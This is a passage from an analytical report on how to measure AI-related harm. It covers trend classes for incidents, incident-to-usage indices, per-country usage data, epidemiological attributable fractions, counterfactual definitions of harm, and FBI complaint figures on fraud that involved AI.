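For self-driving cars, harm grew 1.9-fold and exposure grew 3.3-fold, so the harm rate fell to 0.58 of its earlier value. The two directions together determine the class.

| Class | Exposure | Harm rate | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently, perhaps regulate |
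| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring, as safeguards may be working |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people who are still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Possibly nothing new |
| Unclassifiable | Unclear or flat | Unclear or flat | Collect better data |

A question is unclassifiable if even one of its trends is unclear or flat. To allow for errors, the researchers give each estimate an uncertainty factor, which they choose by judgement. The factor for mileage is 1.5, so they treat the 2025 figure as very likely to lie between about 125 and 281 million miles. They then draw many random values from such ranges and classify each draw. After adjusting for doubt about the direction of each trend, they give self-driving cars a weight of 91% for Mitigating, 7% for Unclassifiable and 2% for Escalating. They also class chatbot conversations about self-harm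 as Mitigating.

The researchers could not classify deepfake investment scams or wrongful arrests based on facial recognition. For the arrests, they measured exposure by the share of US jurisdictions whose police use the technology. In the last available survey, from 2020, police used it in 54 of 268 cities, and the researchers extrapolated a range of 25% to 56% for 2025. This measure also counts each city once, regardless of how many searches its police run per year.

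The label "Mitigating" could mislead a ministry, because crashes involving self-driving cars nearly doubled and the burden on the population depends on the number of crashes as well as the rate. The framework's guidance is to read each class alongside the underlying estimates.

The main advantage of comparing trends is that they can be right even when the recorded levels are badly wrong. In the earlier example, a database held about 262 entries for country A and 16 for country B, although the true amounts of harm were equal. If harm doubles in both countries and the share recorded in each stays the same, the entries rise to about 524 and 31. Each country's trend is correct because its recorded share is the same in both years and cancels out. The comparison of levels between countries is as wrong as before, because their recorded shares differ.

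The ministry could compare growth, for example whether fraud rose faster in Kenya than in Norway. Even that requires stable reporting within each country, which seems doubtful for AI. If people in country B became better at recognising AI's part in a harm, and did so in 60% of cases instead of 50%, entries would increase by a fifth with no additional harm.

### Comparing incidents with usage

Insurers need a harm rate to set prices, and some have tried to build a rough one. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), who include people from insurance companies, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, they built an index of incidents and an index of usage, both covering 2023 to 2025, and set each series to 1 in its first year where data allowed.

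The incident index averages four series:

- entries on generative AI in the AI Incident Database
- lawsuits involving generative AI
- OpenAI's figures on content moderation and on reports to a US child-protection centre
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and on reports to the same centre

The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. The index counts spending twice to balance the consumer measures.

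By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%. The researchers recalculated this ratio leaving out each series and each pair of series in turn, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. It rose sharply in the version that left out both the incident database and the lawsuits and used only the companies' own figures, partly because those figures were incomplete for 2023.

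Trout and colleagues acknowledge many biases in their measures. They suspect that the incident database misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine and less newsworthy, which would make the ratio fall even if the systems were no safer. The number of lawsuits depends on lawyers' interest as well as on harm. Company figures rise when a company invests in detecting misuse, and they include harms that the company prevented. Usage measures are affected by models that reason at length, which process far more text for each task, and by Google adding AI to ordinary searches.

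The direction may well be right, but the size of the fall depends heavily on which series are compared. Database entries roughly doubled while company spending grew 25-fold, a fall of more than 90% relative to spending. The only comparison within a single provider, between OpenAI's moderation figures and ChatGPT messages, shows a fall of 12.5% from 2024 to 2025. Neither index measures how serious the incidents were, and neither can be split by country, because they mix lawsuits mostly from the United States, moderation notices from the EU and users from around the world.

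### Usage data by country

Microsoft publishes the broadest comparison of AI use by country. It covers 147 economies and starts from anonymised data from over a billion Windows devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Microsoft adjusts the data for other kinds of device, internet access and population to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product. In the second quarter of 2026, this share was 18.8% worldwide, 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's figures.

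The estimates are weakest for countries with little data, which limits their use in a cross-country table. Microsoft gives these countries the average for their region, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa therefore have identical values. Coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China is also limited. The measure leaves out AI features built into other software, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026).

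*How people are using GenAI chatbots* (Mollins, Descubes and colleagues, 2026), from the OECD's AI team, measures chatbot use through web traffic because surveys such as Eurostat's cover a limited set of countries and dates. It takes estimates of unique visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from the web-traffic company Similarweb and divides them by population. Across the countries in the Global Partnership on AI, average use rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. The measure excludes AI built into other products and is less reliable for small countries.

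These sources can differ enough to change a conclusion. Microsoft put AI use in the United States at 28.3% in the second half of 2025, about half the 57% in the AmeriSpeak survey. The two measures define use differently, but switching from Microsoft's figure to the survey's would roughly halve the American harm rate per user.

Sources can also differ on how fast AI use is growing. Mollins and colleagues found that use in Japan more than doubled during 2025, while Microsoft reports growth of 34% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The different periods may explain some of the gap. Under the pragmatic framework, a harm in Japan that had grown by 50% would count as Mitigating with the first figure and Escalating with the second.

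AI companies hold much better data on personal exposure but publish little of it by country. The company series that Trout and colleagues found are mostly global totals, apart from OpenAI's moderation figures for the EU and reports to the US child-protection centre. The pragmatic framework estimates American use of ChatGPT from an outside figure that about 18% of its users were in the United States. Parikh and colleagues contrast this with pollution and medicines, where governments require reporting and researchers have independent access to the data. They propose compulsory data sharing and registries of AI exposure.

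Even complete chatbot logs would leave out most ambient exposure, such as decisions influenced by AI systems at banks, insurers, employers and hospitals. To measure it, these organizations would have to report how many decisions their systems influenced in each country. Neither Microsoft nor the OECD's team attempts to measure this.

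## What share of a harm AI causes

Suppose a ministry knows how many people lost money to fraud last year, and in how many of those cases the fraudsters used AI. It still doesn't know how much of the loss to attribute to AI, because some of the victims would have fallen for an ordinary phone call. For that it needs the attributable fraction, which is the share of the loss that would not have happened without AI.

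### From the AI-involved share to the attributable fraction

*Estimation of attributable fractions for time-to-event outcomes* (Talbot, Mésidor and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the attributable fraction that compares the actual population with one in which nobody is exposed.

Attributable fraction = (actual harm − counterfactual harm) ÷ actual harm

Nobody can observe the counterfactual harm, so epidemiologists estimate the fraction from the relative risk (RR), which is the risk of harm with the exposure divided by the risk without it. For scams, the natural unit is the attempt. If 1% of ordinary attempts succeed and 1.5% of similar attempts with AI succeed, RR is 1.5, and one in three successes with AI would not have happened otherwise.

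Attributable fraction among the exposed = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

With an RR of 1.5, one third of the successful scams that use AI are attributable to it. The fraction for all successful scams also depends on how common AI is. Let p be the share of attempts that use AI and r the success rate of ordinary attempts. The average success rate is (1 − p) × r + p × RR × r, or r × (1 + p(RR − 1)). Without AI it would be r. Dividing the difference between these two rates by the average rate cancels r and gives the fraction attributable to AI, p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)).

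Attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + p(RR − 1))

Morton Levin introduced this formula to estimate how much lung cancer smoking causes, according to *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024). It is hard to apply to fraud because fraudsters don't report their failed attempts, so nobody knows p. The police may know only p_c, the share of successful scams that involved AI. A formula by the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen uses p_c instead.

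Attributable fraction = p_c × (RR − 1) ÷ RR

If AI is involved in 40% of successful scams and makes attempts 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the attributable fraction is 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 13%. Out of 1,000 successful scams, 400 involved AI. About 267 of those would have succeeded without it, so AI caused the other 133. The share of scams involving AI is therefore three times the share AI caused. Even if AI made attempts ten times as likely to succeed, the attributable fraction would be 36%, still below 40%.

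Levin's formula uses AI's share of all attempts, which is about 31% in this example. It is easy to put the 40% into this formula by mistake, which would give 17%.

### More attempts as well as better ones

These calculations assume that AI doesn't change the number of attempts, but it can also let a fraudster make more of them. If AI raises the number of attempts by a factor of 1.3 and their average success rate by a factor of 1.2, harm is 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56 times what it would have been without AI.

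Attributable fraction = 1 − 1 ÷ 1.56 ≈ 36%

A study that compared success per attempt would find only the factor of 1.2, which gives a share of 17%. If AI doubled the number of attempts but made each one 20% less likely to succeed, AI would appear in such a study to reduce fraud, although the total had risen by 60%. Persuasion experiments that compare one message with another also leave out volume.

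Starting from the total avoids this problem. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) proposes multiplying the baseline damage from cybercrime by the percentage increase that AI causes. It estimates the baseline at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% increase would add $100 billion, or 17% of the new total (the attributable fraction). But the paper leaves the size of the increase to future research and concludes that cybercrime data are too incomplete to show such an increase directly. A ministry would therefore probably have to estimate AI's effects on the volume and success of cybercrime separately, then multiply them.

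### Five assumptions

The case for applying the epidemiologists' formulas to AI rests on five premises:

1. Exposure to AI is something researchers can define.
2. It multiplies the risk by a reasonably stable factor.
3. Exposed and unexposed cases are otherwise alike, or researchers can adjust for the differences.
4. One person's exposure does not change the risk of people who are unexposed.
5. A world without the exposure is a meaningful comparison.

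"AI" is a much vaguer exposure than smoking, and a vague definition can inflate the result. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that someone could attribute 100% of breast cancer to being over 15 years old. Similarly, if AI includes machine translation and the algorithms that rank search results, almost every online scam involves it. Researchers can avoid this by defining a narrow exposure, such as "a synthetic voice spoke to the victim". They can still use Talbot and colleagues' method when chatbots tailor their answers to each user, because it requires a well-defined unexposed state but lets them group all the exposed states together. The result then describes the mixture of systems that people used that year.

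The relative risk can also vary widely between places. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) gives the example of the gene for phenylketonuria, which can cause severe intellectual disability only if the diet contains enough of the amino acid phenylalanine. In a population that eats little of it, the gene's attributable fraction approaches zero. Similarly, a cloned voice might succeed often where banks transfer money instantly, and rarely where they hold large payments for a day. The relative risk can also go out of date. Parikh and colleagues note that the most rigorous studies of AI's effects tested models that newer ones have surpassed.

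Researchers can deal with this variation by estimating the relative risk separately for each group and period. In a hypothetical population described by Ferguson and colleagues, high blood pressure multiplies the risk of a disease by 1.5 among active people and by 3 among inactive people. Using the overall relative risk of 2 gives an attributable fraction of 34.6%, when the correct answer is 38.5%. This error is modest, but it could be much larger if a country used a relative risk estimated somewhere with very different banks or chatbots.

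Confounding, where exposed and unexposed cases differ in some other way that affects the outcome, is harder to deal with. For example, professional gangs might adopt AI before amateurs do, but they would be more successful even without it.

| | Attempts with AI | Successes | Attempts without AI | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 400 | 60 (15%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Amateurs | 100 | 3 (3%) | 400 | 8 (2%) |
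| Total | 500 | 63 (12.6%) | 500 | 18 (3.6%) |

AI multiplies the success rate by 1.5 in both groups. Without it, the professionals would have succeeded 50 times and the amateurs 10 times, for a total of 60 successful scams instead of 81. The true attributable fraction is therefore 26%. An analyst who ignored the difference between the groups would compare the overall success rates with and without AI, 12.6% and 3.6%, get a relative risk of 3.5 and attribute 56% of the scams to AI.

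With the relative risk adjusted to 1.5, Miettinen's formula gives the correct 26%, but Levin's still gives only 20%. Levin's formula assumes that the attempts with AI would otherwise have succeeded at the average rate, but most came from professionals. Ferguson and colleagues say that the Global Burden of Disease study nevertheless uses Levin's formula, and that exposure estimates are easier to find for the whole population than for cases.

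Confounding can make a large difference in real data too. Benichou (2007), in *Biostatistics and epidemiology*, describes a study of oral cancer in which adjusting for other factors reduced the fraction attributable to smoking from 51.3% to 30.6%. For chatbots, Parikh and colleagues warn that adolescents prone to depression may be more likely to seek a chatbot's support, which would make chatbots look more harmful than they are. They suggest using natural experiments, such as a change to a platform's safety filters, that alter people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their health.

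The formulas also fail when AI affects people who don't use it, as with the classmates whose feeds change because of another teenager's behaviour. The definition of the attributable fraction still applies, because it compares the total harm in two worlds, including harm to non-users. Researchers can estimate those totals by comparing whole schools or regions that adopted a system at different times. But companies often release a model everywhere at once, which leaves no region to compare.

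Levine's main objection is that the imagined world without the exposure depends on which intervention removes it. Diets, liposuction and a catastrophe could all reduce obesity, but they would have very different effects on the number of deaths. Similarly, banning voice-cloning apps and delaying bank transfers might both end cloned-voice scams, but the delay would also stop many ordinary scams. Levine considers it meaningless to call the fraction the preventable share of a disease if no intervention is available to remove the exposure.

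This objection seems to rule out reading the fraction as a forecast of what a policy would achieve. It is weaker against using the fraction for accounting, where the comparison serves as a fixed reference point. Comparing every country with a population of lifelong non-smokers shows where smoking does the most damage, even though nobody expects any country to become one. An account of AI harm could work the same way if it stated its reference point and used it consistently.

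### Choosing the counterfactual

The burden study often compares actual exposure with the pattern that would produce the least disease. For smoking that means no exposure, but *Distribution of Major Health Risks* explains that zero is impossible for body mass index or cholesterol, so researchers choose another minimum. They can also choose a less ambitious comparison. *Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding* lists four that Murray and Lopez distinguished in their work on disease burden: the theoretical minimum, a plausible one, a feasible one that some population has already achieved, and one that cost-effective measures could reach. The choice changes only the counterfactual harm term in the definition.

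At least three comparisons make sense for AI: no AI, the same AI with better safeguards, and the tool people would have used instead. Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot about the dose of a medicine, and 50 of them take a harmful dose that year. These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

| Counterfactual | People who take a harmful dose | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| The same chatbot with better safeguards | 20 | 60% |
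| A web search or the leaflet in the box | 40 | 20% |
| No AI anywhere | 55 | −10% |

The last fraction is negative because pharmacies would also lose the software that warns them about dangerous prescriptions. All three fractions are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. A regulator deciding what to require of the developer would use the first. The second shows how the chatbot changed people's risk, and the third shows the effect of the technology as a whole.

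For the ministry's table, the tool people would have used seems the best main comparison, because it reflects what residents would really have done. The same chatbot with the same error rate would then have a higher attributable fraction in Norway, where a patient might otherwise have called a nurse, than in a remote part of Kenya, where a patient might have had nobody to ask. That would fairly describe what each population lost, but readers could mistake it for evidence that the chatbot is more dangerous in Norwegian. A second column could use the same standard of safeguards for every country, much as the burden study uses one life expectancy.

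The burden study's 2015 round, *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, also distinguishes attributable burden, the reduction in today's burden if past exposure had been different, from avoidable burden, the reduction in future burden if exposure changes now. For lung cancer, these reductions can be decades apart. The gap is probably much smaller for scams, but it could matter for harms that develop slowly, such as dependency on a chatbot.

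### When a worse outcome counts as harm

Philosophers have a similar debate about individuals. On the counterfactual comparative account of harm, an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. The attributable fraction applies this comparison to a population. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses two well-known problems with the account, and both have counterparts in measuring AI harm.

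The account treats failing to help someone as harming them. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman harmed him, which sounds wrong. The same objection applies to the 60% in the table above. If no chatbot on the market has the better safeguards, the developer could say it failed to provide a benefit and did not cause harm.

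The account also gives the wrong answer when something else would have caused the same harm. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

Beckers and colleagues respond with a formal definition. It uses a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how each event depends on others, and a default utility, a level of well-being against which to judge the outcome. An action harms a person if two conditions hold:

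- The outcome is worse for the person than the default.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The definition's test for causation can hold some facts of the actual situation fixed. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill Batman, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. Keeping the golf clubs did not harm Robin, because he had no reason to expect them. If he had been Batman's caddy for years and received a set every season, the default would be that he receives one, and keeping the clubs would have harmed him.

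A stronger notion, strict harm, also requires that the alternative would not have been even worse. Beckers and colleagues illustrate it with a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. The crash injures the driver, Bob, but less severely than hitting the car would have. If the system could only hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that it could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If that option was available and Bob is right about his driving, the system strictly harmed him.

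In another hypothetical case, a diagnostic system that is more accurate than doctors overall misses an operable brain tumour that a human would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human diagnosis would have achieved. The hospital argues that using the system was the best policy and that only outcomes possible under that policy should count. The definition doesn't settle such disputes, but it shows that the two sides disagree about the default.

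Richens, Beard and Thompson object that this definition is too permissive, because an action can cause an outcome worse than the default without intuitively being a harm. Their own definition, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), compares an action with a default action instead. Beckers and colleagues reply with the example of a doctor who prescribes a standard medicine to a patient who turns out to have a very rare and severe allergy. If following the guidelines is the default action, the rival definition implies that the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong.

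A statistical office can start counting without resolving this dispute, but it first needs to choose a default and an alternative for each harm. The burden study already has something like a default, since it counts every death before the reference life expectancy as a loss. For wrongful loan refusals or misinformation, someone would have to decide what people were entitled to expect.

### Net and gross harm

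Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *Quantifying Harm* (2022) discusses an example from Richens, Beard and Thompson that shows why benefits matter. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Out of 100 patients, 20 die with either treatment and 50 die without treatment, so each treatment saves a net 30 lives.

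Compared with no treatment, both treatments save a net 30 people. Treatment 1 saves 30 and kills nobody, while treatment 2 saves 40 but kills 10 who would have recovered untreated. Doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, so they apparently care about gross harm as well as the net result.

Beckers and colleagues calculate the harm differently because they also compare the treatments with each other. They find that treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die but would have survived with treatment 2, and that treatment 2 harms 20%. They reject "no treatment" as the default because a hospital could then avoid all harm by treating nobody. A "no AI" default has the same weakness, since a hospital that refused useful diagnostic software would appear to harm no one.

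The attributable fraction measures only the net effect. If a chatbot causes 30 poisonings in a country and prevents 40, the net figure is minus 10, which doesn't show the 30 poisonings it caused. Benichou notes that negative fractions have no meaningful interpretation and suggests calculating the share of harm prevented instead. That would avoid the negative number, but the share prevented is also a net figure, so it wouldn't show the 30 poisonings either.

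A government deciding whether to ban a system needs the net figure. For cybercrime, Lukosiute and colleagues think that figure could even be favourable, because AI also helps defenders. But the people who benefit from a system are often not those it harms. *Quantifying Harm* points out that people would judge a policy that harms 1,000 randomly chosen people quite differently from one that harms 1,000 members of a poor minority. The ministry should therefore show harms and benefits in separate columns where it can.

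Gross harm is harder to estimate. A trial that recorded only deaths would find the same 20% for both treatments above, and would not show that one of them had killed anyone. Investigations of individual cases can sometimes show this, which is a reason to keep incident databases even though they miss most harms.

### Cases that would have happened anyway

In epidemiology, Greenland and Robins distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred by the end of the study period without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a causal part. Every excess case is etiologic, but an etiologic case might have occurred within the study period even without the exposure.

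In their example, 24 of a group of former soldiers develop leukaemia within 20 years of a nuclear test that exposed them to radiation. Without the radiation, 18 would have. The radiation may have given leukaemia to six extra people and left the other 18 cases unchanged. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, so that it played a part in all 24. The excess fraction is 25% either way, but the etiologic fraction is 25% in the first situation and 100% in the second. Comparing the soldiers with an unexposed group, however large, cannot show which situation occurred.

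In this section, "attributable fraction" means the excess fraction. In the earlier example, 267 of the 400 scams that involved AI would have succeeded without it, but a cloned voice may still have been what deceived some or all of those victims, so AI played a causal part in between 13% and 40% of all scams. The AI-involved share is a reasonable upper limit as long as victims and police recognise AI when fraudsters use it.

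The share also depends on the length of the period. If a gang with a cloned voice robs the pensioner in March, and another gang would have robbed her in October, she is an excess case in a table for the first half of the year but not in an annual one. Greenland and Robins give the extreme example of rabies. It killed almost everyone who developed it in the nineteenth century, but all of them would have died within 120 years anyway, so the excess fraction over that period is zero. When timing matters, they suggest measuring the time lost, as the burden study does with years of life. This works for deaths but helps less with fraud, because losing the money in March is not much worse than losing it in October.

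*Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) shows that the gap between the two kinds of case widens as other causes become more common. A country with a lot of ordinary fraud could therefore have a low attributable fraction for AI, because other fraudsters would soon have reached many of the same victims. This could happen even if cloned voices deceived as many people there as in a country with little other fraud.

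The distinction also matters in court. Greenland and Robins discuss proposed US legislation that would have compensated people only if there was more than a 50% chance that the exposure had caused their disease. Using the excess fraction as that probability is biased against the victim. If the relative risk is 1.5, the excess fraction is only one third, even for a pensioner who certainly heard a cloned voice, but the true chance that the voice contributed to her loss could be close to 100%.

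### Why the shares can exceed 100%

Suppose AI is responsible for 50% of a country's successful scams and lax identity checks at banks are responsible for 60%. The shares add up to 110% because a scam that needed both causes counts towards both shares. The shares of disease attributed to smoking and high blood pressure can overlap in the same way.

If the two causes act independently, so that removing one leaves the proportional effect of the other unchanged, the combined share is 80%.

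Combined fraction = 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

Out of 1,000 scams, strict identity checks would prevent 600. Removing AI as well would prevent 200 of the remaining 400. AI also accounts for 300 of the 600 scams that the checks would prevent.

Benichou describes making the shares add up by removing the causes one after another. If AI is removed first, it gets 50% and the banks get the remaining 30%. If the banks are removed first, they get 60% and AI gets 20%. Averaging over both orders gives AI 35% and the banks 45%. The average is convenient for a chart, but only a particular order can match a sequence of policies that a government could carry out.

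The same caution applies to adding the shares for different uses of AI. If a ministry estimated one share of scams for cloned voices and another for messages written by chatbots, the sum could be wrong even if no scam used both. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two exposures that never occur together. Levin's formula yields 16.7% for one and 37.5% for the other, which add up to 54.2%, but the correct combined figure is about 44%. The sum is too high because each calculation leaves the other exposure's extra cases out of the total. The ministry would need to estimate the combined share directly.

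The shares also don't determine who should pay. When Greenland and Robins wrote, lung cancer patients who had both smoked and worked with asbestos usually received full compensation from the party responsible for the asbestos, although in many cases smoking was just as necessary a cause. A court could similarly hold a bank liable for the pensioner's whole loss, whatever share of the country's fraud the ministry attributed to AI.

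## Fraud: from victim complaints to an AI share

Fraud should be one of the easier AI harms to measure, because most victims notice that their money has gone and the loss is already in dollars. The United States has a national count of fraud complaints that mention AI, published in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. The report records 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. Of these complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million. There are no earlier figures to compare these with, because the report had not covered AI-related losses before, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

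AI-involved share of complaints = 22,364 ÷ 1,008,597 = 2.2%

AI-involved share of losses = $893 million ÷ $20,877 million = 4.3%

The share of losses is higher than the share of complaints because complaints that mention AI report an average loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the overall average. Investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI, make up 19% of the complaints that mention AI but only 7% of all complaints, so the higher average doesn't mean that AI doubles what a fraudster takes.

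| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of all complaints of this type | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Tech support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
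| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to make a company transfer money. The pensioner's case, in which a fraudster cloned a grandson's voice, would count as confidence and romance fraud. The FBI puts losses to such "distress" scams at just over $5 million, less than 1% of the AI total, so the best-known use of AI in fraud cost victims far less than fake investments did.

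The shares by type are approximate because the FBI's full list of crime types covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints that mention AI, and about three-quarters of all complaints.

### What the AI label measures

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" when it contains a reference to AI, so the label depends mostly on what victims noticed and chose to write down. A pensioner who doesn't realize that a caller's voice was synthetic won't mention it, and one who has read about voice cloning may suspect it when the caller was a person imitating someone else. Someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme would also qualify, even if the fraudsters used no AI.

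Only 63 copyright and counterfeiting complaints mention AI, but they account for $10.1 million of the $26.7 million lost in that category, or 38%. Some may come from people who think an AI company copied their work, in which case the AI label covers a harm other than fraud.

The FBI notes that the $632 million is small compared with the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the figures would be the same if victims always recognised AI and most investment fraudsters didn't use it.

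Among complainants aged 17 or younger, 2.7% mentioned AI, compared with 1.6% of those aged 60 or over. The difference may be because fraudsters use AI less often against older people, or because older people are worse at spotting it.

Researchers can correct for both kinds of error if someone measures them. The recognition rate is the share of AI-involved cases in which the victim mentions AI, and the false-suspicion rate is the share of cases without AI in which the victim mentions it.

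True AI-involved share = (labelled share − false-suspicion rate) ÷ (recognition rate − false-suspicion rate)

The table applies this to the 2.2% of complaints that mention AI. The error rates are invented.

| False-suspicion rate | Victims recognise AI in 20% of cases | Victims recognise AI in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.1% | 4.4% |
| 1% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

The AI label is so rare that false suspicion in only 2.2% of the complaints that didn't involve AI could account for all 22,364 complaints that carry it. The labeled share, also 2.2%, therefore isn't a safe lower bound on AI's involvement in the roughly one million complaints the FBI received.

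### The step from $893 million to $6.3 billion

Many victims never complain. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026, updated in July) adjusts for this with an underreporting multiplier, which converts reported harm into an estimate of total harm. In a 2017 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, about 14% of financial fraud victims reported the crime to law enforcement. Dividing 1 by 0.14 gives a multiplier of about 7.1, which raises the $893 million to $6.3 billion and the $20.877 billion to $148.2 billion.

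The Federation considers a multiplier of 7.1 conservative because some studies find that only 4–5% of victims report. *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites one such figure from the Federal Trade Commission. In surveys between 2005 and 2017, about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation, which implies a multiplier of about 20. According to Lukosiute and colleagues, a former head of IC3 estimated that 10–12% of American cybercrime victims reported to it in 2016.

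These rates cover different kinds of complaint. The 14% includes reports to any law enforcement agency, but a multiplier for FBI data should use the share of victims who file with the FBI. The FBI's total leaves out victims who tell only the local police, so the multiplier of 7.1 could be too low for this reason.

A larger problem is that using the multiplier means assuming unreported losses are as large as reported ones. People are more likely to complain about losing a pension than about a parcel that never arrived. One way to check the assumption is to compare the average loss per FBI complaint with the average in a survey, which includes people who never complained. Breen and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 American adults in 2020, and Lukosiute and colleagues reproduce the average losses.

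| Type of crime | Average loss in the 2020 survey | Average loss per FBI complaint, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-delivery and non-payment | $146 | $8,913 |
| Overpayment | $376 | $10,437 |
| Extortion | $759 | $1,374 |
| Advance fee | $1,659 | $20,086 |
| Bank, card and cheque fraud | $3,546 | $15,056 |

The comparison is rough because the FBI's figures include businesses, the categories don't match exactly, and a survey can easily miss the few people with very large losses. But the FBI's averages also include complaints with no loss, which pulls them down. The gap is so wide for most of these crimes that the typical unreported loss must be much smaller than the typical reported one.

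With a reporting rate of 14%, there are about 6.1 silent victims for each one who reports.

Total loss = reported loss × (1 + 6.1 × average unreported loss ÷ average reported loss)

If the average unreported loss is a quarter of the average reported loss, the estimate for AI-related fraud falls from $6.3 billion to about $2.3 billion. If it is a tenth, the estimate is $1.4 billion.

The Consumer Federation of America also applies the same multiplier to every type of fraud, although reporting rates may differ between types. It raises business email compromise losses from $3.05 billion to $21.6 billion, even though the 14% comes from a survey of individuals. A company that has just wired $120,000 to a scammer has a strong reason to tell the FBI quickly, because the FBI can sometimes freeze the money, while a romance scam victim may be too ashamed to tell anyone.

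Reporting habits may also have changed since 2017. Complaints rose by 17.3% and losses by 25.8% in 2025 alone. If part of that rise came because victims became more willing to complain, the multiplier should now be lower. At a reporting rate of 20%, for example, it would be 5.

A uniform multiplier, whatever its size, does not change the AI-involved share, because it cancels out. The $6.3 billion is 4.3% of the $148.2 billion, just as the $893 million is 4.3% of the $20.877 billion. The share changes only if victims who mention AI report at a different rate from other victims. With equal average losses, it would be 8.2% if they were half as likely to report and 2.2% if they were twice as likely. Even a perfect multiplier would correct only for missing complaints, not for AI use that nobody recognised in the complaints that were filed.

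### A global baseline for cybercrime

Lukosiute and colleagues, at the research organisation GovAI, wanted a baseline that relied less on complaints. They reviewed 27 estimates of global cybercrime damage, 20 of which they had calculated themselves from other organisations' data. The estimates used evidence such as victim surveys, records of cryptocurrency payments to criminals, and earnings described by workers who had escaped from scam centres.

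Earlier estimates ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. The highest, $22.5 trillion or about 22% of world GDP, came from one of three RAND Corporation models. That model applied losses from about 900 unusually severe recorded attacks to whole industries. Estimates based on the FBI's 2024 data ranged from $70 billion, if victims reported 90% of crimes, to $630 billion, if they reported 10%.

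The team preferred surveys of random samples, since these include people who never complained. Its final estimate combines three sources.

| Component | Source | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses' and institutions' losses and recovery costs | UK government survey of 2,180 businesses | About $200 billion |
| Individuals' losses | The 2020 survey of American adults | About $200 billion |
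| Spending on prevention | Market researchers' figures for cybersecurity spending | About $100 billion |

These add up to the $500 billion baseline. The paper gives a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and also a much narrower range of $200 billion to $550 billion. The wider range seems the better guide because some of the steps depend heavily on judgement.

The UK survey asked businesses for the cost of only their most disruptive incident in the past year. The average affected business had about 20 breaches or attacks, most of them probably minor, and Lukosiute and colleagues guessed that the year's total cost was three times the cost of the worst incident. The business component would be about $60 billion if only the worst incident cost anything, and about $1.2 trillion if all 20 cost as much. They consider the lower end more likely, because a few bad incidents probably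 cause most of the damage.

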